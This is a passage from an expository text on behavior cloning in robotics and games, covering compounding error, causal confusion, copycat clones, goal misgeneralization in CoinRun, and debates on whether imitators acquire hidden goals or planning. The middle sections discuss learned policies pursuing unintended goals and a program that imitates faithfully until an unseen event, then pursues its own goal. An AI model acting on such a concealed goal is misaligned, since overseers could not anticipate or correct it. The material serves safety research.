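They can grow exponentially, even in systems that look safe. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems in which the effect of any push dies away quickly, both when the robot does nothing and when the expert is in control. They construct a family of such tasks in which every smooth clone, if its randomness doesn't depend on the state, can have an error on the order of

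1.05^H × ε

up to a fixed ceiling. Here ε is the size of error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states. Over 100 steps, the factor is about 130.

The recordings don't show how the world responds to a deviation, because the expert never deviates. In a simplified version, a sideways deviation x becomes either 1.1x or −1.1x at the next step, plus whatever correction the clone applies. The recordings don't show which of the two cases holds. A correction of −1.1x cancels the deviation in the first case. In the second it produces −2.2x, so the deviation more than doubles at every step. With no correction, the deviation grows by 10% per step in both cases. No fixed proportional correction works in both. The full proof uses a two-dimensional system in which doing nothing would be safe, but the clone has to act because it must copy the expert's visible actions.

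In simulations of this system, the clone's error when controlling it rose during training, while its error on held-out recordings fell. Random actions eventually did better than any of the learned policies. The results are even worse if the system is unstable without control. For some such tasks, the error can double at every step regardless of the method used to learn from the recordings, so an error of 0.001 reaches about 1 after ten steps.

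Better data can prevent this. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that error grows only to a limited extent under plain cloning if the expert keeps the system stable and its recorded states are sufficiently spread out. One way to get such data is to add random disturbances during recording. The recordings then show the expert correcting small deviations, which the data in the two-worlds example did not.

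In robots, the output of a cloned policy often goes to a motor controller that pulls each joint toward a target position, like a spring with a damper. In *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, Seo (2026) derives a bound on failure that multiplies the clone's prediction error by how much the controller amplifies errors. The bound is loosest for stiff, weakly damped controllers. A clone with lower error on held-out recordings can therefore fail more often than one with higher error.

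Many robot policies trained by cloning also predict a short sequence of actions from one observation and carry out several of them before taking another. The usual reason, according to *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions give errors fewer chances to compound. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, tested this explanation on 90 simulated tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. A policy that made a new decision at every step, but based it on an observation from several steps earlier, did at least as well as one that executed whole sequences, so the benefit didn't depend on making fewer decisions. Acting on older observations does reduce compounding error, but Lazzati and colleagues found other benefits too. One arises because people react with a delay, so the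 observation from ten steps earlier predicted their actions better than the current one did. A policy cloned from a script that reacts immediately would not get this benefit.

### Off the demonstrated path

These guarantees cover how closely a clone matches its expert in states the expert visits or, in DAgger's case, states the clones reach while the expert is available to label them. They don't determine what the clone does in other states. Two clones that behave identically on the recordings have the same loss, even if one would recover from any disturbance and the other would drive into a wall.

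If the shortest-path planner is moved to the middle of a large empty room, and it has a map and its new position, it recalculates the distances and heads for the exit. What a clone of the wall follower does in the same room, after training in mazes with narrow corridors, depends on its input. If it only senses whether each neighboring cell is open, the room looks like a four-way crossing, which appeared many times in its training data. It turns right and steps forward, finds the cell on its right open again, and circles the same four cells forever. The original wall follower would do the same, so the clone gets stuck because it copies the expert exactly.

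If the clone sees the room through a camera, the image may be unlike anything in the recordings. The clone might go around in circles, drive straight to a wall and then follow it, or stop. Its training did not favor any of these. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) studies a clone that also learns a rule for stopping partway through a task when the environment no longer behaves as it did in training.

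More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. Yu constructs two-action tasks in which even unlimited demonstrations and a known objective can't guarantee that a learner chooses well, but a single informative trial is enough. Foster and colleagues give a related example in which one state would reveal which of two policies the expert follows. The expert never visits that state, so neither plain cloning nor DAgger can use it. A learner that deliberately visited it would identify the expert's policy within a few episodes.

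A clone can learn from its data how to recover. A human driver who drifts and corrects provides examples of recovery, and so does a script that someone disturbs during recording, as long as its rules bring it back. *Physical AI* therefore recommends looking for the causes of failure in factors such as data coverage and the conditions of use, not in supervised learning itself. An RL policy gets some of this coverage from its own mistakes during training. If a bad move leaves the robot in the middle of a room, moves that get it out raise the return, so training reinforces them. But an RL policy can also encounter situations that were absent from training, and its reward doesn't determine its behavior there either.

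The network may instead happen to generalize in a useful way. Suppose a wheeled robot that follows walls wobbles by a few centimeters, and its clone learns to steer back in proportion to its distance from the wall. The same formula may bring the clone back from two meters away, although no recording shows this. A clone that had learned to head for the exit might also recover, by a different route. But a clone might have learned to rely on a cue that merely accompanied the right action. If that cue was a floor stripe that ran beside every wall in training, the clone would follow the stripe even where it led into the middle of the room.

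## Causal confusion: copying the right actions for the wrong reasons

A clone that learned to follow the floor stripe instead of the wall has copied the right actions for the wrong reason. Researchers call it *causal confusion* when a clone relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) introduced the term with an example of two networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One gets images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other gets the same images with the dashboard masked. Both predict the driver's actions accurately, but only the second drives well. The first has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking.

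The training error of such a clone can be very small. Suppose a pedestrian is ahead for 10 consecutive steps out of every 100, the driver brakes on exactly those steps, and the light shows whether the car was braking one step earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" then agrees with the driver on 98 of the 100 steps. It is wrong only on the step when the pedestrian appears and the first step after the pedestrian leaves. But a car driven by this rule never brakes, because its light is off at the start and stays off.

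### Causes and nuisance variables

In de Haan and colleagues' formal setup, the clone observes several variables at each step, X = (X₁, …, Xₙ). Some of them cause the expert's action A, and the rest are nuisance variables. The previous state and action influence both kinds, so a nuisance variable can be correlated with A in the recordings. Once the clone's actions replace the expert's, that correlation may disappear.

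Seeing a value is different from setting it. In the example, the driver brakes on 9 of the 10 steps when the light is on, so P(brake | light on) = 0.9. If someone rewired the light to stay on, the driver would still brake only for pedestrians, so P(brake | do(light on)) = 0.1, where "do" marks a value set from outside. De Haan and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that a learner can get the "do" probabilities right for all settings of X only if it has identified the true causes.

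"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" tested for causal confusion on two control tasks and three Atari games, using experts trained by RL. Some clones also received the expert's previous action, which in the games appeared as a small digit in a corner of the screen. All the clones predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. The reward of clones without the previous action approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew. Clones that received it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the clones that saw the digit predicted the expert's actions better than the others but played worse.

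De Haan and colleagues found the same pattern in earlier driving experiments by Wang and colleagues. A network that was also given the car's past path had a lower prediction error than one that wasn't (0.83 versus 0.99), but it covered about half the distance (145 versus 269) and had about twice as many collisions, though the collision counts varied widely.

Statistical analysis of the recordings may not reveal the causes. In the MountainCar task, in which a car must rock back and forth to get up a hill, the two true causes share 0.38 and 0.71 bits of information with the expert's action, and the nuisance variable falls between them at 0.65. Given the previous state and action, all three add almost no information about the expert's action (0.01 to 0.03 bits), because they are already determined by that previous state and action. Under a standard test, none of the three would count as a cause.

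De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to test experimentally which variables the policy should use. With n variables there are 2ⁿ possible sets of causes, and they train one network to handle all of them. On each training example, a random mask hides some of the variables, and the network also receives the mask. After training, choosing a mask gives a policy that uses only the visible variables. One can find the best mask by asking the expert what to do in the states where the masked policies disagree most, or by running the policies to see which masks earn high returns. The search gives each variable a single weight, so it doesn't have to try every mask.

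In MountainCar and a simulated hopping robot, the search by returns found the correct causes within tens of episodes and recovered most of the lost reward. The method needs variables that correspond to separate features of the world, so for the games, the researchers first had to compress the screen into 30 or 50 variables. When they mixed MountainCar's variables together, the final reward fell from −137 to −145 when the search used returns and from −140 to −165 when it used expert queries.

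The search by returns goes beyond pure cloning because reward determines which inputs the policy may use. The policy still learns what to do with those inputs from the demonstrations. A scripted expert allows an easier solution, since its code lists the inputs it reads and anyone can check them by running the script on altered inputs.

### Repeating the last action

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) traces many reported cases of causal confusion to one cue, the expert's previous action. Even if a clone isn't given this action directly, it can often infer it from two consecutive camera images. If a driver waits at a red light and then sets off, a policy that repeats the driver's previous action is wrong on only one step, when the light turns green. But when the same policy controls the car, it repeats its own previous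 action and never sets off. Wen and colleagues call this the *copycat problem*.

They looked for it in six simulated robot tasks. They hid the robots' velocities, so that one observation was not enough to act well, and gave the clones the last two observations. Then they trained a separate network to predict each policy's next action from its previous nine actions. In every task, the clone's actions were easier to predict than the expert's, with a prediction error about 8 times lower for the hopping robot and 38 times lower for a humanoid. In the running-robot task, some clones never started to move.

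Removing the history isn't a good general solution, because the extra observation still helped in five of the six tasks. On a two-legged walker, the extra observation raised the average reward from 363 to 592, compared with 2,428 for the expert. Wen and colleagues instead removed information about the previous action from the clone's internal features, except for what that action shared with the current one. For the hopping robot, this made the error in predicting the expert's next action about ten times larger, yet raised the average reward from 293 to 683. Adding a penalty on the amount of information in the features raised the reward to 1,086, compared with 1,780 for the expert.

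A similar failure in driving is called the *inertia problem*. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues cloned a driving program in a simulator, giving the clone a camera image and the car's speed. In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always remains still on the next step, so a low speed predicts no acceleration. The clones stopped too often and had trouble setting off again. A clone needs the speed to tell whether to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed, so Codevilla and colleagues kept it as an input. They also trained the part of the network that processes images to predict the speed, so that it would learn visual cues such as clear road and traffic lights. They found that performance can fall as the dataset grows, because most additional driving is uneventful.

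*Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) directly measured which inputs a confused clone used. The clone learned to fly a drone through simulated forests from about 5.5 million frames recorded by a planner that had information the clone lacked. Its median error on held-out frames was 0.02 m/s, but it failed all 60 of its test missions. Lee then replaced one input at a time with the corresponding input from another frame. Replacing the previous velocity command changed the clone's output by 0.85 m/s, whereas replacing the camera image or the goal changed it by 0.01 m/s.

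When Lee withheld the last command, the clone relied on the drone's measured velocity instead. DAgger raised the success rate to 21%, but further rounds did not improve it. The policies still copied the last command on the planner's flights. Lee trained only one network per method, so small differences between methods may be due to chance, but the gap between 0.85 and 0.01 is too large for chance to explain.

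### Treating one's own actions as evidence

In the brake-light example, the clone can see the pedestrian that the driver is reacting to. A different problem arises when the expert acts on a fact that is hidden from the clone. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. The expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. A sequence model, which predicts each item in a record from the items before it, is trained on recordings of the expert and learns that an opened box contains the prize. If the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, it picks a box at random and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, although the real chance is one half.

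Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own action as evidence about the world. In longer tasks, the mistake affects later choices too. Suppose there are five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best, and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. The clone doesn't know. It happens to play machine 3 and wins nothing. The correct use of Bayes' rule ignores the clone's choice and counts only the result:

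P(3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 0.08

A model that treats the choice as if the expert had made it gets

P(3 is best) = (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 0.33

The failure to win should lower the probability that machine 3 is the best from 0.20 to 0.08, but in the second calculation it rises to 0.33, because an expert would be six times as likely to play machine 3 if it were the best. After the machine fails to pay, the chance that the clone plays it again rises from 20% to 27%.

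Ortega and colleagues simulated this task for 20 rounds, three times with each calculation. The model that counted its own choices as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs. In one of them, it played the same wrong machine in 19 rounds and won five times. The model that learned only from the payouts came to favor the best machine in all three runs. Its behavior resembles a search for the best machine, although the model only calculates what the expert would probably do.

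More recordings don't solve this problem. The model correctly learns that the expert's choices reveal the hidden fact, but the clone's own choices don't reveal it. In one solution, which resembles DAgger, an expert who knows the hidden fact corrects the clone's attempts during training. Ortega and colleagues considered doing the same with recordings alone an open problem. They expected the effect to be small when the observations reveal most of what the expert knows. A clone of a wall follower that receives all the script's inputs should therefore avoid the effect, because the script uses no information that the clone lacks.

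### Causal confusion or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, argue that failures like the one with the brake light aren't really about causality. They point out that de Haan and colleagues' experiments have no hidden variable that influences both the inputs and the expert's action, so P(A | X) and P(A | do(X)) are the same, provided X includes everything relevant. Cloning finds the right rule if it has unlimited data that covers every combination of inputs and a network that can represent the expert's policy.

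In the brake-light example, the light and pedestrian cues differ on two steps out of every 100, and the driver's action matches the pedestrian cue on both. A clone that uses the pedestrian has a lower loss than one that uses the light only because of those two steps. If the clone relies on the light, it had too few such examples, or it couldn't represent or find the better rule. Its errors then compound. Spencer and colleagues regard this as ordinary distribution shift, made worse by feedback from the clone's actions.

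Spencer and colleagues tested plain cloning on seven standard control tasks with 25 demonstrations each. The clones matched the expert on one task, where both scored 500 points, and came close on most others, such as a two-legged walker (5,349 against the expert's 5,496). The gap was larger on a four-legged robot (3,353 against 4,186). They conclude that such tasks are too easy to show the problem, so these scores don't disprove it. They also report repeating experiments in which earlier papers, including de Haan and colleagues', had found cloning to be weak, and getting reasonable results with stronger optimization and different networks.

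Their account suggests another remedy, which is to give more weight to the recorded steps that resemble situations the clone gets into. This requires a simulator but no further help from the expert. In 100 steps, the driver sees a pedestrian with the brake light off only once. A clone that never brakes would see this on all 10 steps with a pedestrian, so that recorded step would get ten times its usual weight. The remedy works only if the expert sometimes gets into such situations too.

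The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Spencer and colleagues accept that the clone can fail even with unlimited data if something hidden influences both the expert's action and the clone's inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues make the same distinction, and *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) studies a case in which past observations contain some information about a hidden context. Lee's drone doesn't settle the dispute, because its planner had information that the clone lacked. Spencer and colleagues' account seems better for a script that shares all its inputs with the clone. Confusion is then a problem with the data and training, which a designer can improve.

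### Causal confusion in 2025 and 2026

The problem has persisted in practice. For *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) cloned human players of 15 Atari games, with and without the previous action shown on the screen. Showing it lowered the clones' scores in every game, by about 30% on average, from 1% in Freeway to 64% in Demon Attack. Their method uses recordings of where the players looked to train the network's image features to be most active in the same places. This raised scores over plain cloning by an average of 27% when the previous action was visible and 13% when it wasn't. In Q*bert, the score with the previous action visible rose from 3,597 to 5,840, still well below the 8,646 that a plain clone reached without it. They note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem.

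Misleading cues can also be present without researchers adding them on purpose. In *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025), a robot learned to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Its performance dropped drastically after a mild change to the surroundings.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, describe a case in which the shortcut solves the imitation problem exactly. A large robot model stays fixed, and a small module learns to correct it from moments when a human operator takes over. The module's training target is the operator's action minus the large model's action. If the large model would move the gripper 5 cm to the right and the operator moves it 2 cm, the target is −3 cm. A module that receives the large model's action as an input can cancel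 it by predicting the operator's action and subtracting that input, here 2 − 5. Guo and colleagues prove that training such a module is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch, so the module makes no use of the large model's abilities.

They fix this by withholding the large model's action from the module. On a real socket-insertion task, the success rate rose from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data. The proof doesn't apply to the brake light or to copycat clones, where the cue only happens to predict the action, a distinction Guo and colleagues also make. It also doesn't show that the equivalent solution is bad. With unlimited data and a powerful enough module, cloning the operator from scratch would work well. The harm arises because a small module can't learn the whole task from a few corrections, which is close to Spencer and colleagues' explanation. Guo and colleagues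 consider causal confusion as a whole unsolved, since each known form has needed its own remedy or burdensome queries to the expert.

### The coin at the end of the level

RL policies can learn the wrong cue too. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and during training it was always at the right end of the level. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which a policy remains capable in a new situation but appears to pursue a different objective from the one training rewarded.

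To find out whether the agent was heading for the wall behind the coin or just moving right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept moving right. The critic is the part of the system that estimates future reward during training. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. So the policy and the critic had picked up different cues. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

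Their formal definition has two conditions: the policy earns little reward in the new environment, and its behavior is better explained by treating it as an agent than as a device, according to Orseau and colleagues' test. In a small grid, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and moved at random elsewhere. They didn't run this calculation on CoinRun, where the evidence for a goal is the agent's behavior in the altered levels. They also stress that a policy can misgeneralize its goal without searching internally.

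### Does a confused clone pursue anything?

RL and cloning remove different kinds of wrong cue. An RL policy that braked only when the brake light was on would hit pedestrians during training and lose reward, so training would change it. But "Run right" earned the full reward in every training level, so training did not correct it. A wrong cue can therefore survive RL if following it earns reward while the policy is in control, and it can survive cloning if it predicts the expert's actions while the expert is in control.

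One result from de Haan and colleagues supports this explanation. They trained an imitator by running it in the environment and comparing its behavior with the expert's. On the hopping robot, this imitator did about equally well with and without the previous action as an input, though it needed about 1,500 episodes.

Copycat clones are poorly described as pursuing a goal. "Repeat the last action" explains the running robot that never starts better than a goal of staying still does, because the same habit might keep the robot moving if someone set it moving. This is the kind of rule that counts as a device in Orseau and colleagues' test, where a device chooses its move from the last move and the cell ahead. Lee's drone is an even clearer case. The clone received the goal as an input and copied the actions of its expert, a planner, almost perfectly, but it did not acquire the goal. Giving it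 a different goal barely changed its commands.

Other confused clones could look goal-directed. If the expert in CoinRun always found the coin at the right-hand end, its recordings would be as ambiguous as the RL agent's training levels, and a clone might well learn to run right too. The important difference is whether the cue records what the policy has just done, as a brake light does, or marks a place the policy can steer toward. The clone that follows the floor stripe uses the second kind. If it returns to the stripe whenever someone pushes it away, "stay on the stripe" predicts its behavior well, even though neither the wall-following script nor its programmer had that goal.

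## Whether a goal can be the simplest explanation of the demonstrations

The stripe-following clone could end up with something like a goal because many policies fit the same recordings, and the cloning loss doesn't distinguish between them. Something else about training must determine which one the clone learns, and a common suggestion is a preference for simple explanations. A goal can be a very simple explanation, since "go to the exit" may account for thousands of recorded moves. If training favors short descriptions, it could produce a clone with something like a goal instead of a long list of copied moves.

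### Copying a planner

Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, raised this worry about experts that plan. A flexible model with a bias toward simplicity, trained to copy a person's decisions, should approximate the process behind those decisions, which includes planning. But the copy won't be exact, so the model may plan toward the wrong goal or without the person's limits. For example, the person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model infers a planning process with no such limit. Krueger expects such a planner to have instrumental goals (things that help with almost any aim, such as gaining resources) and so to be dangerous.

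The argument covers any expert, human or not, whose decisions look like long-range planning. Krueger was quite unsure how much it matters. Small errors in the copy may be harmless, and designers could choose models that cannot plan. The expert may also act on information that the model lacks, and the model's solution could then look very different.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply that a good predictor has to fit all the data. They take Krueger to be saying that "achieve X optimally" is a simpler idea than "achieve X the way a person would". But people's recorded actions contain many signs that people aren't optimal, and an explanation that ignores those signs predicts badly. It is also simpler to suppose that people act like people in every situation than that they act like perfect optimizers in a few. The loss doesn't reward an explanation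 for being close to a better one, and if a small change would improve the predictions, training should make it.

Suppose a maze planner looks only ten steps ahead and moves at random if it finds no exit within that distance. A clone might learn to plan without the limit. If some recordings come from mazes with more distant exits, encoding each random move takes 2 bits under a model that includes the limit, because there are four options. If a model without the limit gives the best move a probability of 0.97 and each of the others 0.01, encoding any other move takes −log₂ 0.01 = 6.6 bits, and the average is about 5 bits per random move. Writing the number ten into the model takes only a few bits, so the correct model gives a shorter total encoding after a handful of random moves. But if every recorded exit is within ten steps, the two models make the same predictions and the one without the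 limit is slightly shorter, so Krueger's worry still applies.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, show how general this gap is. They analyze an ideal imitator that considers every computable policy and halves a policy's initial weight for each extra bit of program length. For any program that explains the expert, there is another that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before, and then searches for a way to achieve a goal. The second program is longer by at most

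Δ = K(goal) + K(event) + K(threshold) + d

bits. K is the length of the shortest program that specifies each item, the threshold tells the search how well it must do, and d is a small constant for the search code. The two programs agree about everything so far, so no recording can change their relative weights. The second keeps at least 2^−Δ times the weight of the first, or about a billionth if Δ is 30. More recordings help only by using up the simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly.

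A weight of a billionth would hardly affect a clone that acts on the imitator's predictions. The danger in this paper arises when RL trains a policy to earn reward while staying close to the imitator, because RL can amplify an unlikely behavior that earns high reward. So the two papers are compatible. Fitting all the data makes a goal unlikely if it conflicts with the recordings, but can't exclude a goal that would affect behavior only later. It helps if the imitator can query the demonstrator when its predictions are uncertain. For such an imitator, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022) proves an upper bound on the probability of any event that would have been unlikely under the demonstrator.

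Training a real network doesn't involve comparing all possible programs, which affects both sides of the argument. In a forum discussion of Krueger's post, a critic argued that the recordings would immediately rule out the hypothesis of a dangerously powerful planner. Krueger called this a very good argument, but pictured the training of a deep network as a series of sudden insights with some memorization in between. The network might learn to plan in one such insight and learn the expert's limits only later, so for a while the clone would plan without those limits.

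Cohen and Hutter also address the objection that a copy of a planner must contain a planning routine that could pursue its own goals. They point out that such a routine would work with the goal and options of the person whose actions it helps to predict, and that nothing in the network has to carry out the plan it returns. This answers the objection for a model that only makes predictions, but it is a weaker answer for a clone that controls a robot, because the robot carries out the predicted action. A clone that ran the maze planner's search internally would head for the exit just as the planner does.

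Cohen and Hutter also doubt that a separate goal could stay hidden behind good imitation during training. If a goal-seeking part of the network always output approval of the imitation, a constant signal could replace that part, and training would tend to gradually remove it. They don't consider this argument conclusive, since it depends on the network's architecture.

### Copying a table of moves

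A script has no planning process for a clone to recover. Its moves may still be easiest to describe as movement toward a goal, and we can check this by counting bits. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, explain the method with a sender and a receiver who both have the inputs, here the situations in which the expert acted. The sender transmits a model and then uses it to encode the actions:

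total bits = −log₂ P(model) − log₂ P(actions | model)

The first term is the number of bits needed to state the model, given a prior both sides agreed on. The second is the cloning loss, summed over the recordings and measured in bits. The principle of *minimum description length* is to choose the model with the smallest total.

Suppose a script consists of a table with one of four moves for each cell of an open 10-by-10 grid. Each move takes 2 bits, so the table takes 200. If all the moves lead toward one cell, we can instead describe the script by naming that cell and giving a routine for moving toward it, including a rule for breaking ties between equally good moves. Naming the cell takes log₂ 100, or about 7 bits. If the routine takes 60 bits, the whole description takes about 67, a third as many as the table. The routine doesn't get longer on a bigger grid, so the advantage grows with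 the grid.

If the script departs from this pattern in three cells, listing the exceptions adds about 26 bits (6.6 for each cell and 2 for each move), which brings the total to 93. "Go there, except in these cells" is still much shorter than the table. The table is shorter only when there are 16 or more exceptions.

Whether an exception is worth listing depends on how often it appears in the recordings. If the model gives unexpected moves a probability of 0.01, each visit to an unlisted exceptional cell takes 6.6 bits to encode. Listing the exception takes 8.6 bits once, so it shortens the total description from the second visit on. This is a small-scale example of Cohen and Hutter's point that recurring departures end up in the model. The best model still contains a goal, along with a short list of exceptions.

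The two descriptions predict different behavior in new situations. If the recordings cover only 60 of the 100 cells, a clone that memorized the table could do anything in the other 40, whereas a clone that learned "go there" would head for the target. This second clone would represent a goal without searching, like Sharkey's goal-finder, because it only has to compare its row and column with the target's. If someone built a wall in between, it might push against the wall forever.

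The wall follower's rule describes its moves more briefly than the goal of reaching the exit does. Each move depends on three neighboring cells, each open or blocked, so a table of the moves has eight entries, takes 16 bits and works in mazes of any size. A clone that senses only the neighboring cells would have to store the exit's position, a search routine and a map to predict the same moves from the goal. A plain map of a 10-by-10 maze takes 180 bits, one for each place where a wall may stand between two cells, and every new maze needs another map. Even then, the clone would be wrong whenever the wall follower entered a dead end.

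The trajectories that Orseau and colleagues tested show the same contrast. When the results are converted to bits, the moves of the object that turned at walls took 29 bits to encode as a device's and 66 as an agent's. The moves of the object that went straight to the magenta balloon took 26 bits as a device's and 16 as an agent's, but the 16 bits don't include the route planner, and counting it could reverse this second result. For some systems, the two kinds of description are about equally simple. Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described by the rule "heat when it is too cold" or by the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

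A short description of a policy also doesn't determine which goal the policy has. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, split a policy into a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. They note that the reward is usually much shorter than the policy, especially in planning tasks, which supports Krueger's premise. But some of the simplest pairs that fit the policy use a trivial reward for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Others use the negative of that reward, with a planner that minimizes reward. So favoring short descriptions may favor a compact program for the robot's moves without determining what, if anything, the robot is trying to achieve.

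### Training doesn't find the shortest description

Network training doesn't simply minimize description length. Plain cloning minimizes only the second term of the total, and adding the first term may not be enough. Shaw and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. A network trained in the usual way was right on all the training strings but on only 56% of longer ones, where guessing would get about half. A network trained from random starting weights on an approximation of the full description length ended up with a model of about 2.8 million bits and was right on 60% of the longer strings. When they started from a solution built by hand, the model took about 870 bits and was right on all of them. The short solution scored better on the objective, but training from random weights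 didn't find it.

Training can even move a network away from a short solution it already has. Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, started with small networks that perfectly predicted strings from simple formal languages. One handled matched parentheses and took 113 bits to describe. They ran an evolutionary search that changed this network to improve its score. When the score included description length, the resulting network still took 113 bits. When the score was prediction loss alone, with a cap on network size, the result took 353 bits. This larger network fit the training strings better than the original, but its loss on a full set of test strings was 15% above the optimum because it had picked up accidental patterns in the training sample. Gradient descent, with or without the standard penalties on large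 weights, also moved the networks away from the exact solutions.

A network can also predict its data well without learning the compact law behind it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it predicted them accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further to output the force on a planet, using a small set of examples that should have been enough if it had learned Newton's law of gravitation. Instead, its outputs implied nonsensical laws that differed between subsets of the data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer had learned piecemeal heuristics.

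None of these experiments involved a goal, but "go to the target" is a compact description of the same kind. A clone of the 100-cell script might therefore learn several separate rules for different regions, such as "go right in the left half", even though specifying the target would take fewer bits.

### When search would help

The description-length argument is clearest for simple goals. Learning to search is a bigger step. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues) lists features of a task and a training method that might make learned search more likely. Its reasons are theoretical and mostly concern RL.

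One condition is variety. Suppose a task comes in N versions, each of which needs its own policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization, where one bit halves the set of policies under consideration. It can spend all of them on ready-made heuristics, or spend f bits on building a search routine that contributes x bits each time it runs. Each version then gets

(P − f)/N + x

With P = 1,000, f = 200 and x = 10, heuristics alone provide 100 bits per version when N = 10, and adding search lowers this to 90. When N = 100, heuristics alone provide 10 bits per version, and adding search raises this to 18. Search therefore becomes worthwhile as the number of versions grows. But the clone of a wall follower can use one rule in every maze, so a thousand mazes count as a single version.

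Another condition is pressure to compress. In a long maze, a list of every turn takes more bits than a general program for finding a path. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training on just one maze might therefore produce a program that solves all mazes. But the right-hand rule also solves any simply connected maze, and it is shorter than a search program, so pressure to compress favors search only if no simple rule works.

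Predicting people may also favor search, because people often weigh options, and a network that can reproduce this may be able to use the same machinery for its own search. Memory also favors search, since a search has to store intermediate results. A limit on computing time instead favors heuristics worked out during training. A model that learns a separate answer for every input will never be an optimizer.

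Finally, training must be able to reach a search routine through small improvements. Half a search routine may be useless, so gradient descent could miss a complete one that would perform very well. The parity experiment shows that a good solution can be out of reach in this way. This doesn't always prevent training from finding search, though, since researchers have found signs of learned look-ahead in a chess network.

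Cloning a simple script meets few of these conditions, whereas cloning an expert that plans across many different tasks meets most of them.

### Does an imitator need goals to generalize?

In another forum discussion, one participant argued that a clone of a goal-directed expert has to become goal-directed too. The expert's action in a new situation depends on what it is trying to achieve, so it is hard to see how a clone could predict that action without doing the same sort of computation. A clone that can't do that computation would fail to generalize and would be more like a tool than an agent.

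Others replied that such a clone would be goal-directed only to the extent that its expert is. More ability would help the expert achieve their own aims, but would only make an imitator better at copying the expert as they are. The participants also discussed what happens if the expert switches goals. A system that keeps learning from the expert would switch too. A network that has finished training would probably continue with the old goal, unless it had also learned how the expert decides to switch.

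The first argument is plausible if "generalize" means matching a planner's choices in situations that call for new plans. But today's clones often don't generalize this way. The clone of the Mario planner got stuck against obstacles that the planner would have cleared. One participant made a similar point about cloning a person who gathers resources. If a new kind of resource appeared, a clone trained by today's methods might collect it, ignore it or burn it.

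If the expert is a script, the argument supports the opposite conclusion. A clone needs the wall-following rule to predict what a wall follower will do beside a detached block. A clone that had learned to get to the exit would leave the block, so its prediction would be wrong.

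## How cloned policies score against their teachers and against reinforcement learning

A clone that predicted its script perfectly would earn the same score as the script, but clones of complicated scripts often score far lower. Researchers have measured this gap in the computer game NetHack and the gridworld BabyAI, and in both cases they also trained RL agents with the same network architecture. They compared scores and how much training each method needed, but not what the networks had learned internally.

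### A bot with a list of priorities

To win NetHack, a player must find an amulet in a randomly generated dungeon of more than 50 levels and carry it back to the surface. A single mistake can end the game. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which turned the game into a testbed for reinforcement learning, treated winning as out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing programs by their in-game score. The score rises with the depth a player reaches, the enemies killed and the gold collected. It is an imperfect measure because expert players can win while keeping their score low.

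The hand-coded bot AutoAscend won the NetHack Challenge, a 2021 contest between scripted and learned programs. Its median score was almost three times that of the best learned entry. The bot contains no neural network and works from a priority list of hard-coded routines (Hambro, Raileanu and colleagues, 2022, *Dungeons and Data*). Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2023), in *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, count eleven main strategies, such as fighting monsters, choosing safe food and exploring. A controller checks conditions at every step to choose the next strategy. The bot stays on the first level until its character has gained enough experience, then descends quickly (Jeurissen, Perez-Liebana and colleagues, 2024, *Playing NetHack with LLMs*).

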